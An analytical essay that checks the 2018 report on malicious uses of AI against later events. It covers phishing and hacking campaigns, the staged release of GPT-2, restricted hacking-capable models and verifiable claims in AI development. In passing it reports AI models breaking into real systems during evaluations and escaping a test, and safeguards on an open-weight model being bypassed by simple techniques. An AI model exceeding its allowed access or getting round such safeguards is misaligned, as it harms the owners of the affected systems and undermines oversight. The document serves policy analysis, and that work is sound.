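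Some incidents fall outside the 2018 report's framework, which assumes an attacker who chooses the target. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) recounts how, in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems while their developers were evaluating them. In most cases the models got in by basic means. Nobody had meant to harm the owners of those systems, so these were not malicious uses as the report defined them.

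### Drones, robots and vehicles

For physical attacks, Brundage and colleagues worried more about the misuse of ordinary products than about new inventions. Americans had registered more than 670,000 drones in 2016 and 2017. The Islamic State and Hamas had already used drones in attacks, all of them flown by human pilots. Brundage and colleagues expected autonomy to let one person do what had taken a group, to let untrained people shoot like marksmen, and to put more distance and time between attackers and their victims. They also foresaw attackers taking over self-driving cars or service robots. In a story in the report, an assassin buys a common brand of cleaning robot for cash and uses it to kill a finance minister, and the police have no further leads.

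The 2018 report made a clearer prediction about the balance between attack and defence for physical attacks than for attacks on computers. It expected attackers to gain an advantage over defenders in the near term. A large email provider can protect millions of people with one spam filter, but a drone attack can happen anywhere, and each place needs its own equipment. Airports and military bases can afford radar, nets or lasers, but a crowded street usually has none of these. Defenders also can't keep using a defence against many drones if it costs far more than each drone it stops.

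The report also described some points at which governments could intervene. One Chinese company, DJI, held about 70% of the world market for consumer drones, so a rule for a few manufacturers would have reached most buyers. Governments could also restrict drone sales, as they do gun sales, and rich countries already controlled explosives fairly well. Governments mostly lack these options for software, which anyone can copy. But the report predicted that the drone market would become less concentrated as commercial uses grew, and treaties on autonomous weapons would not stop a terrorist.

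The 2018 report acknowledged that armed drones are dangerous even without AI. More drone attacks would therefore confirm its forecast only if autonomy had made the attacks larger, easier or harder to trace. The evidence from Anthropic and the NCSC is about computer networks, so it cannot show whether this has happened.

### Surveillance and propaganda

One of the two political dangers the report forecast was that governments would use AI to watch and control their citizens. Brundage and colleagues argued that many authoritarian states could already collect data on most of the population but could not afford to have people go through it. If software picks out the few minutes of video worth watching, or the likely leaders of a protest movement, surveillance costs less per person. The report made the same argument about criminals using AI for phishing.

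In the accompanying story, a man who is angry about corruption writes long posts online, orders materials for a protest sign and buys some smoke bombs for a speech in a park. The police detain him because a system that is "99.9% accurate" has flagged him. That figure is weaker evidence against him than the officer thinks, because if such a system watched ten million people, a hundred of them dangerous, it would flag nearly all of the hundred and also about 10,000 harmless people.

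The second danger is deception. The report forecast realistic fake videos of politicians, automated propaganda tailored to individual voters in swing districts, and floods of automated posts that make true information hard to find. It also anticipated that once forgery became easy, a guilty person could dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The authors thought that authoritarian governments and movements that thrive on distrust would benefit even if nobody believed the forgeries.

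Some of these changes had begun by the time Brundage and colleagues wrote the 2018 report. Automated accounts had pushed political messages during the Syrian civil war and the 2016 US election, though many were controlled by people or ran on very simple software. Deepfakes spread on Reddit in late 2017 before Reddit and other sites restricted them. Brundage and colleagues thought these restrictions had probably slowed the spread somewhat among less skilled users, and took this as a sign of how much influence platform companies have.

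Claims about political influence are harder to check than claims about hacking. The 2018 report said it was unclear how far bots had changed public opinion. The phishing experiments offer some indirect support, because they show that software can tailor a message to a stranger for a few cents and that people respond more to tailored messages. But opening a link about one's own work is a much smaller step than changing one's vote, and a propagandist who triples the number of clicks may not change any votes.

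### Which forecasts came true

The report's five-year window, which closed in early 2023, determined which technologies it considered and was not strictly a deadline for attacks. In the University of Cambridge's publicity for the report, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke of the next five to ten years, which would extend the period to 2028. The table uses the 2023 date and covers the digital forecasts, which the experiments and official findings directly address.

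| Forecast | Verdict | Main evidence | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software makes targeted phishing cheap | Borne out in experiments | Personalisation for about $0.03 an email | Demonstrated on Twitter in 2016; for email at scale only in 2026 |
| Attacks become faster, cheaper and more numerous | Borne out | NCSC finding of November 2026 | After the window |
| AI speeds up the discovery of software flaws | Borne out | NCSC statements on the surge in flaws found and fixed | The surge came in 2026, after the window |
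| AI automates sophisticated hacking | Partly borne out | 80–90% of tactical work in the campaign Anthropic reported; people did the rest | After the window |
| AI makes attacks more effective as well as more common | Partly borne out | AI phishing beats generic phishing but trails human work in the largest study | After the window |
| AI brings new kinds of attack | Not borne out in the NCSC's findings | Attackers exploited only familiar weaknesses | — |
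| Attacks become harder to trace | Not borne out in the documented cases | Anthropic named a likely state sponsor | — |

The dates are when someone documented an attack or ability, which may have first occurred earlier. Brundage and colleagues warned that investigators often cannot tell whether a phishing email or a network of hijacked computers involved AI, human labour or simple automation. Criminals may well have used AI before February 2023 without anyone noticing. The 2025 campaign became known because Anthropic could observe how its own product was used, but an attacker who runs a downloaded model leaves the developer no record of that use.

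The same problem affects the verdict on tracing. An attack that nobody can trace is unlikely to appear in a public report that names a culprit, so the published cases are biased towards those that investigators solved. The NCSC gives some independent reason to doubt the report's prediction, because it found the new attack software noisy and easy to detect, although Martin also reports its warning that later versions may be stealthier. But detecting an intruder is easier than identifying one, and the prediction was about identification.

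The verdict of "not borne out" for new kinds of attack is also limited in scope, because the NCSC was describing break-ins at organisations. Its finding provides little evidence about impersonation by synthetic voice or attacks that trick an AI system into misinterpreting visual input, both of which the 2018 report had predicted.

Overall, the 2018 report's forecasts about the cost and scale of attacks were more accurate than its forecasts about new kinds of attack. This is roughly what its argument would lead one to expect, because making an existing attack cheaper only requires software that does a known job adequately, while a new kind of attack requires an ability that no human has. Most of the forecasts that came true did so late, after language models had become far more capable than anything the report describes.

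### Whether attackers or defenders gain

Brundage and colleagues tried to identify what would determine whether attackers or defenders prevail, but did not predict which side would win in the end. They considered a period starting about five years after publication, when both sides would use AI widely but still need people. The year 2026 falls within that period.

The 2018 report expected attackers to benefit from the openness of AI research, and predicted that limits on publication would slow less capable attackers but not a determined government. Defenders would benefit from the same scalability as attackers, but much would depend on who had the defences. Governments and large companies would install them first, so the most catastrophic attacks would also be the least likely. Small firms, poor states and individuals would depend on the protection built into the products they bought, and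 on other people's diligence, since people cannot secure the company computers that hold their data.

The authors drew from this the rule of thumb that defence is likely to prevail where the solution is visible, needs little coordination and suits the interests of those who must carry it out. Finding flaws in one's own software before an attacker does fits this well, and they listed it among their reasons for optimism. They thought that protecting people from manipulation, which does not fit, would be much harder than protecting machines.

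Recent evidence partly supports the optimism about software. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, says AI is enabling people to find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and the project that maintains the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. As of early November 2026, experts had not seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

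Three weeks later the same agency reported the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both statements can be true, because attackers can switch to AI without the total number of attacks rising as fast as the number of flaws found. The attackers the NCSC observed were exploiting old weaknesses that the victims had left open. A software maker's repair does not protect an organisation that has not installed it, or whose problem is a forgotten password. According to Martin, the agency believes that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

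The number of repairs is also an ambiguous measure of progress. A thousand fixes in a month could mean that the Linux kernel is running out of serious flaws, or that better tools have revealed how many it always had. To tell which, one would need to know how many flaws remain and how long each goes unrepaired on users' machines after it is discovered. If AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster but people install updates no sooner than before, attackers gain.

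Dave Chismon, a senior technical official at the NCSC, thinks attackers have the advantage for now. According to Martin, he argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. AI systems that defend a network on their own are not yet mature enough to rely on. An attacker whose software fails can try again elsewhere, but a hospital whose defensive software wrongly shuts down a server may harm its patients.

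Defences against phishing show the same difficulty on a smaller scale. In 2024, Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 363 phishing emails, and it caught 97.25% of them, including some that had fooled people. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 18 legitimate emails, so the true false-alarm rate could be well above 10%. An office worker who lost one genuine email in ten would soon turn the filter off. Heiding and colleagues concluded that language models strengthen attackers' incentives far more than they help defenders.

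AI systems are still becoming more capable. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI.

According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), nobody had planted a flaw in the test network for the models to find. The agency advised organisations to expose less of their equipment to the internet and to install security updates within hours. A large bank may manage that, but a small firm with no security staff probably will not, and will have to rely on suppliers to install the updates.

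## Researchers' responsibility and limits on publishing AI work

If many potential victims cannot defend themselves in time, another option is to keep the most dangerous tools away from attackers for longer. In 2018, Brundage and colleagues listed, as an area for further research, the disputed suggestion that researchers might publish some results late, in part or not at all. They did not include it in their four recommendations. The second recommendation, on dual-use research, gave only mild examples, such as advising policymakers or thinking about how others might apply a project before choosing to work on it.

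Machine learning researchers posted much of their new work online for free, often with the source code, and those who held something back usually wanted to protect intellectual property. In computer security, by contrast, people who find a flaw in important software normally give its maker a chance to fix it before they make it public. Brundage and colleagues asked whether AI needed a similar custom. They did not endorse a particular scheme, and they stressed that openness helps researchers build on one another's work.

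### Three ways to share less

One option was *risk assessment before publication*. Researchers would ask what might happen if a new capability became widely available, then decide how much to reveal. They could describe a result vaguely, outline the method, or release everything, including the source code, the trained model and a tutorial. The less they release, the more skill and computing power both criminals and other researchers need to reproduce the result. Brundage and colleagues gave the example of software that imitates a particular person's voice, which would be useful to both fraudsters and people who test a company's defences. They imagined an institution that would hold back a paper until safeguards existed, while still crediting its authors with being first.

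Under *central access*, customers use a capability through a provider without getting the technical details. Companies already sold image recognition this way. A provider can forbid malicious use in its terms and limit how fast customers send requests, which would hamper a mass phishing campaign. But an attacker may be able to copy a model by sending it many queries and studying the answers. Central access also shuts out honest researchers who want to examine the technology and gives the provider's staff more opportunity to misuse it.

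The last option was *sharing among trusted organisations*, modelled on the groups in which companies exchange information about cyberattacks. Members might have to show that their security was good, or accept random inspections. Brundage and colleagues suggested that such a group could share AI research on hacking and use it to find flaws in software. Members would publish the research if they concluded that wider release would do no harm.

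Brundage and colleagues expected that some researchers would not comply with limits on publishing, and that well-funded spies could steal what the rest withheld. They also warned companies not to cite misuse as an excuse for secrecy when their real concern was competition. They recommended that anyone who restricts publication give the reasons publicly, so that others can evaluate them, and pointed to biologists' open debate about gain-of-function research, which makes organisms more dangerous in order to study them. This works less well for AI companies, because outsiders who cannot examine a model have little way to check its developer's claims about its dangers.

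### Education, standards and whistleblowing

Any of these schemes would depend on the judgement of individual researchers, so Brundage and colleagues also wanted to promote a culture of responsibility. They acknowledged that little was known about how to create one. Nobody had done long-term research on whether ethics education changes the decisions AI researchers later make, and students might treat a course as a formality. Ethical standards, such as the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, could become a technological version of "greenwash" unless an institution made sure people followed them.

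*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* develops its ideas on whistleblowing the least. It raises the questions of how well legal and other protections for whistleblowers have worked in other fields, and whether they might help prevent the misuse of AI. Its appendix of research questions has entries for education and ethical standards but none for whistleblowing. The report also calls for a better public story about AI than the "robot apocalypse" or the "automation boon", and suggests that "dual-use" might serve.

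### The staged release of GPT-2

The first large test of limited publication came a year later, on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists misleading news, impersonation, abusive posts, and spam or phishing as the misuses the company feared. OpenAI published a paper and a much smaller model but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew others could reproduce the model, but hoped few would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what to do.

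Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the 2018 report and the announcement, which had seven authors. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote the next day that Brundage had been heavily involved in the decision. This is good evidence that the report and the decision were connected through people, but it does not show that the report caused the decision. OpenAI itself cited its 2018 charter, in which it had predicted that security concerns would reduce its publishing. In *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?*, Haydn Belfield, who also co-wrote the report, listed the decision among the "promising developments" that followed it, without claiming that one led to the other.

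In February, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It revised its stance in May, as MIT Technology Review reported, and planned to release larger and larger versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the four steps of the release.

| 2019 | Size of model released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
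| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, to help others build detectors |
| August | 774 million | The first version of OpenAI's report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI also arranged for four American research groups to study the larger models early. Its standard agreement required partners to report every four weeks and to send OpenAI their papers 30 days before submitting them to a publisher. OpenAI could block a paper only on safety grounds. This arrangement resembles the sharing among trusted organisations that the 2018 report described. Each agreement took a long time to negotiate.

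### What OpenAI and its partners found

OpenAI's staff watched public forums where people had organised disinformation or hate campaigns. They found people talking about misusing GPT-2 but no sign of anyone writing code to do it, and the talk had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the talk to press coverage and acknowledged that they could not see what governments or skilled criminal groups were doing.

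The partners' results were less comforting. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on the writings of four kinds of extremist, and it produced text that matched each ideology fairly consistently. At Cornell, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain asked people to judge the model's continuations of a New York Times article. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's text credible about 66% of the time and the two larger versions' text credible about 75% of the time, close to the score for real articles. The researchers had picked the most readable three or four of every 20 outputs, so these figures show what a propagandist could do by selecting the best text. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the largest model's text was only slightly more credible than the next largest's, which weakened the case for continuing to withhold the largest model.

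OpenAI could also detect text from the full GPT-2 model with about 95% accuracy, though less reliably for short passages. Its detector was based on RoBERTa, a different and smaller model that needed only samples of GPT-2's writing to learn from. For detection, at least, OpenAI could therefore help defenders by publishing GPT-2's outputs without the model. Some researchers had argued, by contrast, that developers should release a text generator because it was the best defence against itself.

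Solaiman and colleagues gave the lack of observed misuse as one reason for releasing the full model in November. That lack is weak evidence about what an immediate release would have done, since most of the people they were watching had access only to the smaller versions.

### The critics' case and the reply

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), whose name is on the title page of the 2018 report, sharply criticized OpenAI, saying that it had published a list of dangers without rigorously assessing them and had let journalists try the full model while researchers could not. EFF also rejected the comparison with responsible disclosure, in which a security researcher keeps a flaw secret for a limited time so that the software's maker can fix it. No company could fix the public's willingness to believe fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for releasing the model. EFF feared that other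 companies would follow OpenAI's example and stop publishing, and it asked OpenAI to give academics full access. OpenAI later gave a few groups this access through partnerships, and the release in November settled the complaint about the missing date.

Hugh Zhang, writing in the online magazine The Gradient (*OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, 2019), distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones. People who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored photograph, whereas knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. On this view, the best defence against GPT-2 was to make everyone familiar with it. The magazine also published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which objected that fake media had never been easier to make and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

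Zhang's argument works better for public propaganda than for phishing. People who know that emails can be fake still have to decide whether a particular email is fake. In the largest experiment on AI phishing, some recipients clicked despite their security training.

Howard was undecided. He estimated that reproducing GPT-2 would cost about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months, which would give people time to prepare. But a government running a disinformation campaign could easily afford this, while small organisations trying to defend themselves against one could not. Two researchers at Brown University published a similar model in August, six months after the announcement and three months before OpenAI released its own. But copying GPT-2 was harder than the cost suggests. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained a model of the same size, but reported in *Addendum* that it performed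 much worse. After talking to other researchers, he decided not to publish it.

Howard's worry about who could pay fits OpenAI's conclusions. Solaiman and colleagues thought staged release would mainly affect people with low or moderate skills, whom their monitoring had found least able to misuse the model. The delay therefore probably prevented little harm. Its main benefit was the research OpenAI and its partners did in the meantime.

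Five years after the decision, Clark, who had since moved to Anthropic, compared it to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and wrong about when (quoted in Willison, 2024, *3rd June 2024*). Willison notes that by then anyone could train a model like GPT-2 for about $20.

### From central access to structured access

OpenAI handled GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, differently, offering it in 2020 as an online service for approved users. This was much like the central access that the 2018 report had described. Tech Policy Press reports that customers paid between a tenth of a cent and 7 cents for about a thousand words, and that nobody outside OpenAI and Microsoft could see the model's inner workings. OpenAI feared that people would use a freely available GPT-3 to mass-produce disinformation, but it also had a product to sell. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much each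 motive mattered, a difficulty Brundage and colleagues had foreseen.

Toby Shevlane of Oxford developed the idea into a theory in *Structured Access* (2022). He argues that debates about publication should not be about which information to share, because a developer can let people use a trained model without giving them a file they can copy. He compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

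Shevlane divides the controls into two kinds. *Use controls* determine who can use a system and for what. *Modification and reproduction controls* stop users from altering or copying the system to get around the use controls. A developer who releases the model itself loses both kinds of control, because users can retrain it to do what the developer trained it to avoid.

He argues that releasing only part of the information seldom helps, because people who know enough to use a technology for good usually know enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers once released a chatbot but withheld the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Anyone who found a substitute for the code online could use the whole chatbot, while the release was useless to everyone else. A developer also cannot take back information once it is released, whereas it can change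 the rules of an online service or close a customer's account.

All of this assumes the developer can keep the file secret. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the model later. Someone leaked it after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

The main objection to structured access is that it concentrates power in AI companies. Shevlane replies that companies could let another body make the decisions about access, or governments could regulate those decisions.

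### Restricting models that can hack

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's dangerous ability to find flaws in software. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Nolan (2026) reported for Fortune that Anthropic worried the model would make large-scale attacks more likely that year. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It also committed up to $100 million in free use.

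This closely matches the 2018 suggestion that trusted organisations share AI hacking tools to find flaws, though Anthropic does not cite the report in its announcement. It also avoids two of EFF's criticisms of GPT-2, because software has makers who can repair its flaws and outsiders confirmed the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview and found one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded. Anthropic still had a commercial interest, since participants would pay for the model once the free use ran out, and it chose the participants. In October it replaced the arrangement with three tiers of access, for which security professionals can apply.

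A Chinese company, Z.ai, soon faced a similar decision about an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the parameters because the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Trusted partners got the model first, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said that to their knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The delay lasted two weeks, compared with nine months for GPT-2, a far less capable model.

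Two weeks was apparently not enough to make the safeguards effective. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them in 64–100% of simulated attacks. The same techniques all failed against protected versions of Claude. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the weakness is common to open-weight models. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people who have a model's parameters can often easily reverse the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. A developer also can't block these people or withdraw the copies they have made.

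### How long a restriction lasts

If an equally capable open-weight model will appear soon, withholding a closed model only delays access to its capabilities. Several groups have estimated this delay by comparing open-weight models with earlier closed models.

| Who measured it and when | Ability | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
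| AISI, through most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

AISI concluded that the gap in hacking had narrowed. Its estimate for 2026 is based on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, independently found that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier, at hacking. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the research group's findings, gives a gap of 6–7 months for the newer GLM-5.3, so the narrowing may not have continued.

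*How far behind are open models?* reports that open models trail closed ones by 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones. Developers may be tuning open models to the public tests, in which case the real gap is larger than public scores suggest.

These differences affect how much time Project Glasswing gained. Fasano and colleagues write that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", less than six months after its announcement. Epoch AI's estimate, counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, implies that the model matches the best closed models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Z.ai's own figures, as KIberblick reports them, also suggest that GLM-5.3 trails the leading closed models, because it finds flaws as well as those it was compared with but is worse at exploiting them.

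### The openness dispute in 2026

Supporters of restriction now have a better example than GPT-2 in Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, its participants found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. That figure doesn't show how many flaws were repaired, but the delay gave defenders a specific task. Supporters can also point out that Anthropic's testers easily got past GLM-5.3's safeguards and that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release.

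Supporters of openness can reply that the head start is short and benefits only selected organisations. Everyone else needs tools they can afford and control. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Defenders can run the last two on their own machines without sending private data to another company. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke in. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, as arguing that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated, because ransomware gangs can change their tactics in a week and hospitals can't adapt that quickly.

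Cheap attacks strengthen the critic's point. Open-source developers often publish the repair for a flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with the model can therefore learn about a flaw from its repair and exploit it before the update arrives.

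## What makes a claim about AI development verifiable

When OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai each withheld a model, saying it was too dangerous to release, most people had to take the company's word for it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* is about making such statements easier to check. It defines a *verifiable claim* as a falsifiable statement for which people can offer evidence and arguments about how likely it is to be true.

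A statement is falsifiable if some possible observation would count against it. The 2020 report lists claims that AI developers might make, and some are easier to falsify than others. One is a promise to act in line with society's interests. It doesn't specify whose interests count or how to measure them, so a company could defend almost any conduct as consistent with it. Another is a promise to follow the company's stated data usage rules, which would be refuted by one record of an employee breaking them.

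Computer scientists often use "verification" more strictly. In *formal verification*, they prove mathematically that a program or chip has a certain property, such as never reading memory outside its allotted area. The proof gives certainty as long as its assumptions hold, such as that the chip works as described. In 2020, engineers could already prove some properties of the hardware that AI runs on, but formally verifying all of that hardware was a distant goal. No proof can settle many other claims about AI companies, such as whether staff follow a policy. The 2020 report therefore focuses on evidence that makes a claim more or less likely to be true.

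### Claims, arguments and evidence

The 2020 report took its method of organising evidence from safety engineering. An *assurance case* is a documented, structured argument that uses evidence to support a top-level claim. Engineers call it a *safety case* if the claim is that something is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the formal safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and notes that carmakers, healthcare providers and people responsible for the safety of tall buildings have since adopted it. In some industries, a regulator grants a safety certificate only if it finds the safety case convincing.

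Many of these cases follow a framework called Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), which is common in the nuclear, aviation and defence industries. Suppose the top-level *claim* is that a reactor will shut down safely in a power cut. The engineers divide it into *subclaims*, one of which might be that the control rods drop into place without electricity. The *evidence* for this might be records of test drops. The *argument* is the reason the evidence supports the subclaim, for example that the tested rods have the same design as those in the reactor. The engineers should label anything they assert without support as an *assumption*.

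Writing the argument down separately from the test results is useful because a reader may accept the results and still deny that they prove the claim. For instance, years of heat may have warped the rods in the reactor, while the tested rods were new.

### A worked example

The 2020 report opens with the question of whether a user can check how private a translation service is. It doesn't work through an answer, but its ten mechanisms suggest what one would look like.

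Suppose a law firm wants to translate its clients' contracts. If a translation company says only that it takes privacy seriously, the firm has nothing to check. A more useful claim would be that nobody outside the firm can read the contracts or recover their contents, even though the company uses them to improve its system. A contract could leak while a computer is translating it, from a stored copy, or from a model that memorised it during training. To support its claim, the company has to rule out all three kinds of leak and show that its precautions will last.

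| Subclaim | Possible evidence | Mechanisms that could supply it | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and intruders cannot read a contract during translation | A signed proof that an approved program is running in an isolated part of the chip | Secure hardware; privacy-preserving machine learning | Researchers have broken into some isolated areas |
| The company uses the contract only for translation and training, then deletes it | Logs of every access to the file; an outsider's inspection of them; an account of computing power that reveals any undeclared project | Audit trails; third-party audits; compute measurement | Someone may have made a copy that no log recorded |
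| The trained model does not reveal the contract | A mathematical limit on how much one document can influence the model; failed attempts to extract text from it | Privacy-preserving machine learning; red teaming; bounties; interpretability; computing power for academics who repeat the tests | A better attack may succeed |
| The precautions stay in force | Repeated inspections; a record of past failures and the company's response | Third-party audits; incident sharing | A clean record may mean that nobody reported the failures |

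Different kinds of argument connect this evidence to the subclaims. The limit on one document's influence can be proved, but the attempts to extract text support only a statistical argument. If testers plant 1,000 invented sentences in the training documents and fail to recover any, they can be about 95% confident that their method would recover fewer than 0.3% of such sentences, but they learn little about other methods. The claim that the company will keep its precautions in place rests on a judgement about people. The whole case also assumes that the law firm's computers are secure.

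Dividing the claim also shows how doubts add up. If the firm is 95% sure of each of the four subclaims, and they are independent, it should be only about 81% sure that all four are true. Strong evidence about the chip therefore can't make up for poor evidence about deletion.

### Why verifiability matters

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* gives three reasons for wanting verifiable claims. First, people whom AI might harm, and their representatives, deserve to be able to scrutinise what developers say. Second, users and policymakers can raise their standards once they can tell whether a developer has met them. Third, competing developers may give up safety or privacy to get ahead if they cannot check each other's precautions.

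The race argument comes from *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), which names five conditions that favour cooperation. A made-up example shows how these conditions fit together. Two developers each choose whether to be careful or cut corners, and the table gives the payoff to one of them.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
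| **Developer is careful** | 10 | 0 |
| **Developer cuts corners** | 8 | 4 |

Suppose the developer thinks its rival will be careful with probability *q*. Being careful then earns it 10*q* on average, while cutting corners earns 8*q* + 4(1 − *q*). Being careful earns more if *q* is above two-thirds. A developer that is only half sure its rival will be careful will therefore cut corners, but it might decide to be careful if it could check whether its rival was.

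Askell and colleagues call confidence in the rival (*q* here) "high trust". They also say cooperation is more likely if developers gain a lot when everyone is careful ("shared upside", the 10) and suffer when nobody is ("shared downside", the 4). It also helps if a careful developer loses little when its rival is careless ("low exposure", the 0) and a careless one gains little when its rival is careful ("low advantage", the 8).

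Verification directly improves only trust, and trust isn't always enough. If the payoff of 8 were 12, perhaps because the first company to market wins most of the customers, cutting corners would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A developer that confirmed its rival was being careful would learn only that it could overtake that rival by cutting corners.

Checking can still help in this case if a developer that gets caught loses enough. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which outsiders may discover that a developer has skipped precautions, and nobody then adopts its product. In the example, a one-in-three chance of losing everything would cut the average gain for skipping them from 12 to 8, so a developer that trusts its rival would again do better by taking precautions. But this depends on customers or regulators acting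 on what they discover.

An experiment suggests that the pressure to cut corners is hard to remove. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes this kind of game, in which players choose each round between advancing one step safely, at a cost, and one and a half steps unsafely. The leader wins a prize when the race ends, but each unsafe move raises the risk that the winner suffers a setback. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people did not play significantly more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, but their position in the race and their opponents' moves did.

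The paper suggests more transparency and monitoring as remedies, but unsafe play persisted even though the players were already responding to each other's moves. Transparency may reassure a developer whose rival takes precautions, but it gives a developer whose rival skips them a reason to do the same. The 2020 report's argument is therefore strongest where most developers would prefer to be careful and doubt only that the others will be.

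Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar argument in September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He called for AI companies to slow down and to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes have. He described this access as the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. Anthropic committed to providing it without waiting for its rivals, and had begun working with such evaluators by November. However, Amodei wanted the companies to act together, with government support, to set common limits on the pace of progress. This difference fits the race argument fairly well, since admitting evaluators hurts a company much less than falling behind.

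Amodei also thinks competition can improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He has an obvious stake in this account, but if he is right, verifiability also matters because recruits can reward a good practice only if they can tell it from good publicity.

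### What verification cannot do

The 2020 report acknowledges that verifiable claims would not be enough to make developers behave responsibly. One problem is that narrow claims are easier to verify than broad ones, but the public usually cares more about the broad ones. A tester can establish how a system scores on a particular safety measure much more easily than whether the system is safe. In the translation example, even conclusive proof that the system protects privacy would not show whether its translations were accurate enough to rely on in court.

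People may never check a claim even when they can. Consumers who say they value privacy often choose a product for its convenience or brand, and *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* adds that the burden of checking shouldn't fall on them. This also weakens the race argument, since a developer has little to fear from exposure if its customers stay.

Finally, people without power over a developer may gain nothing by refuting its claims. For example, someone denied a loan by a faulty system might prove the error and still have nowhere to appeal.

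### Who chooses the claims

Because narrow claims are easier to support, a developer that wants to look trustworthy can pick a few it is sure to meet, decide what counts as meeting them, and stay silent about the rest. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that this remains a problem even though the European Commission has had the power since August 2026 to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose AI and run its own tests. The EU's code of practice tells companies at which stages to disclose information, but largely lets them decide what is relevant and what counts as an adequate justification.

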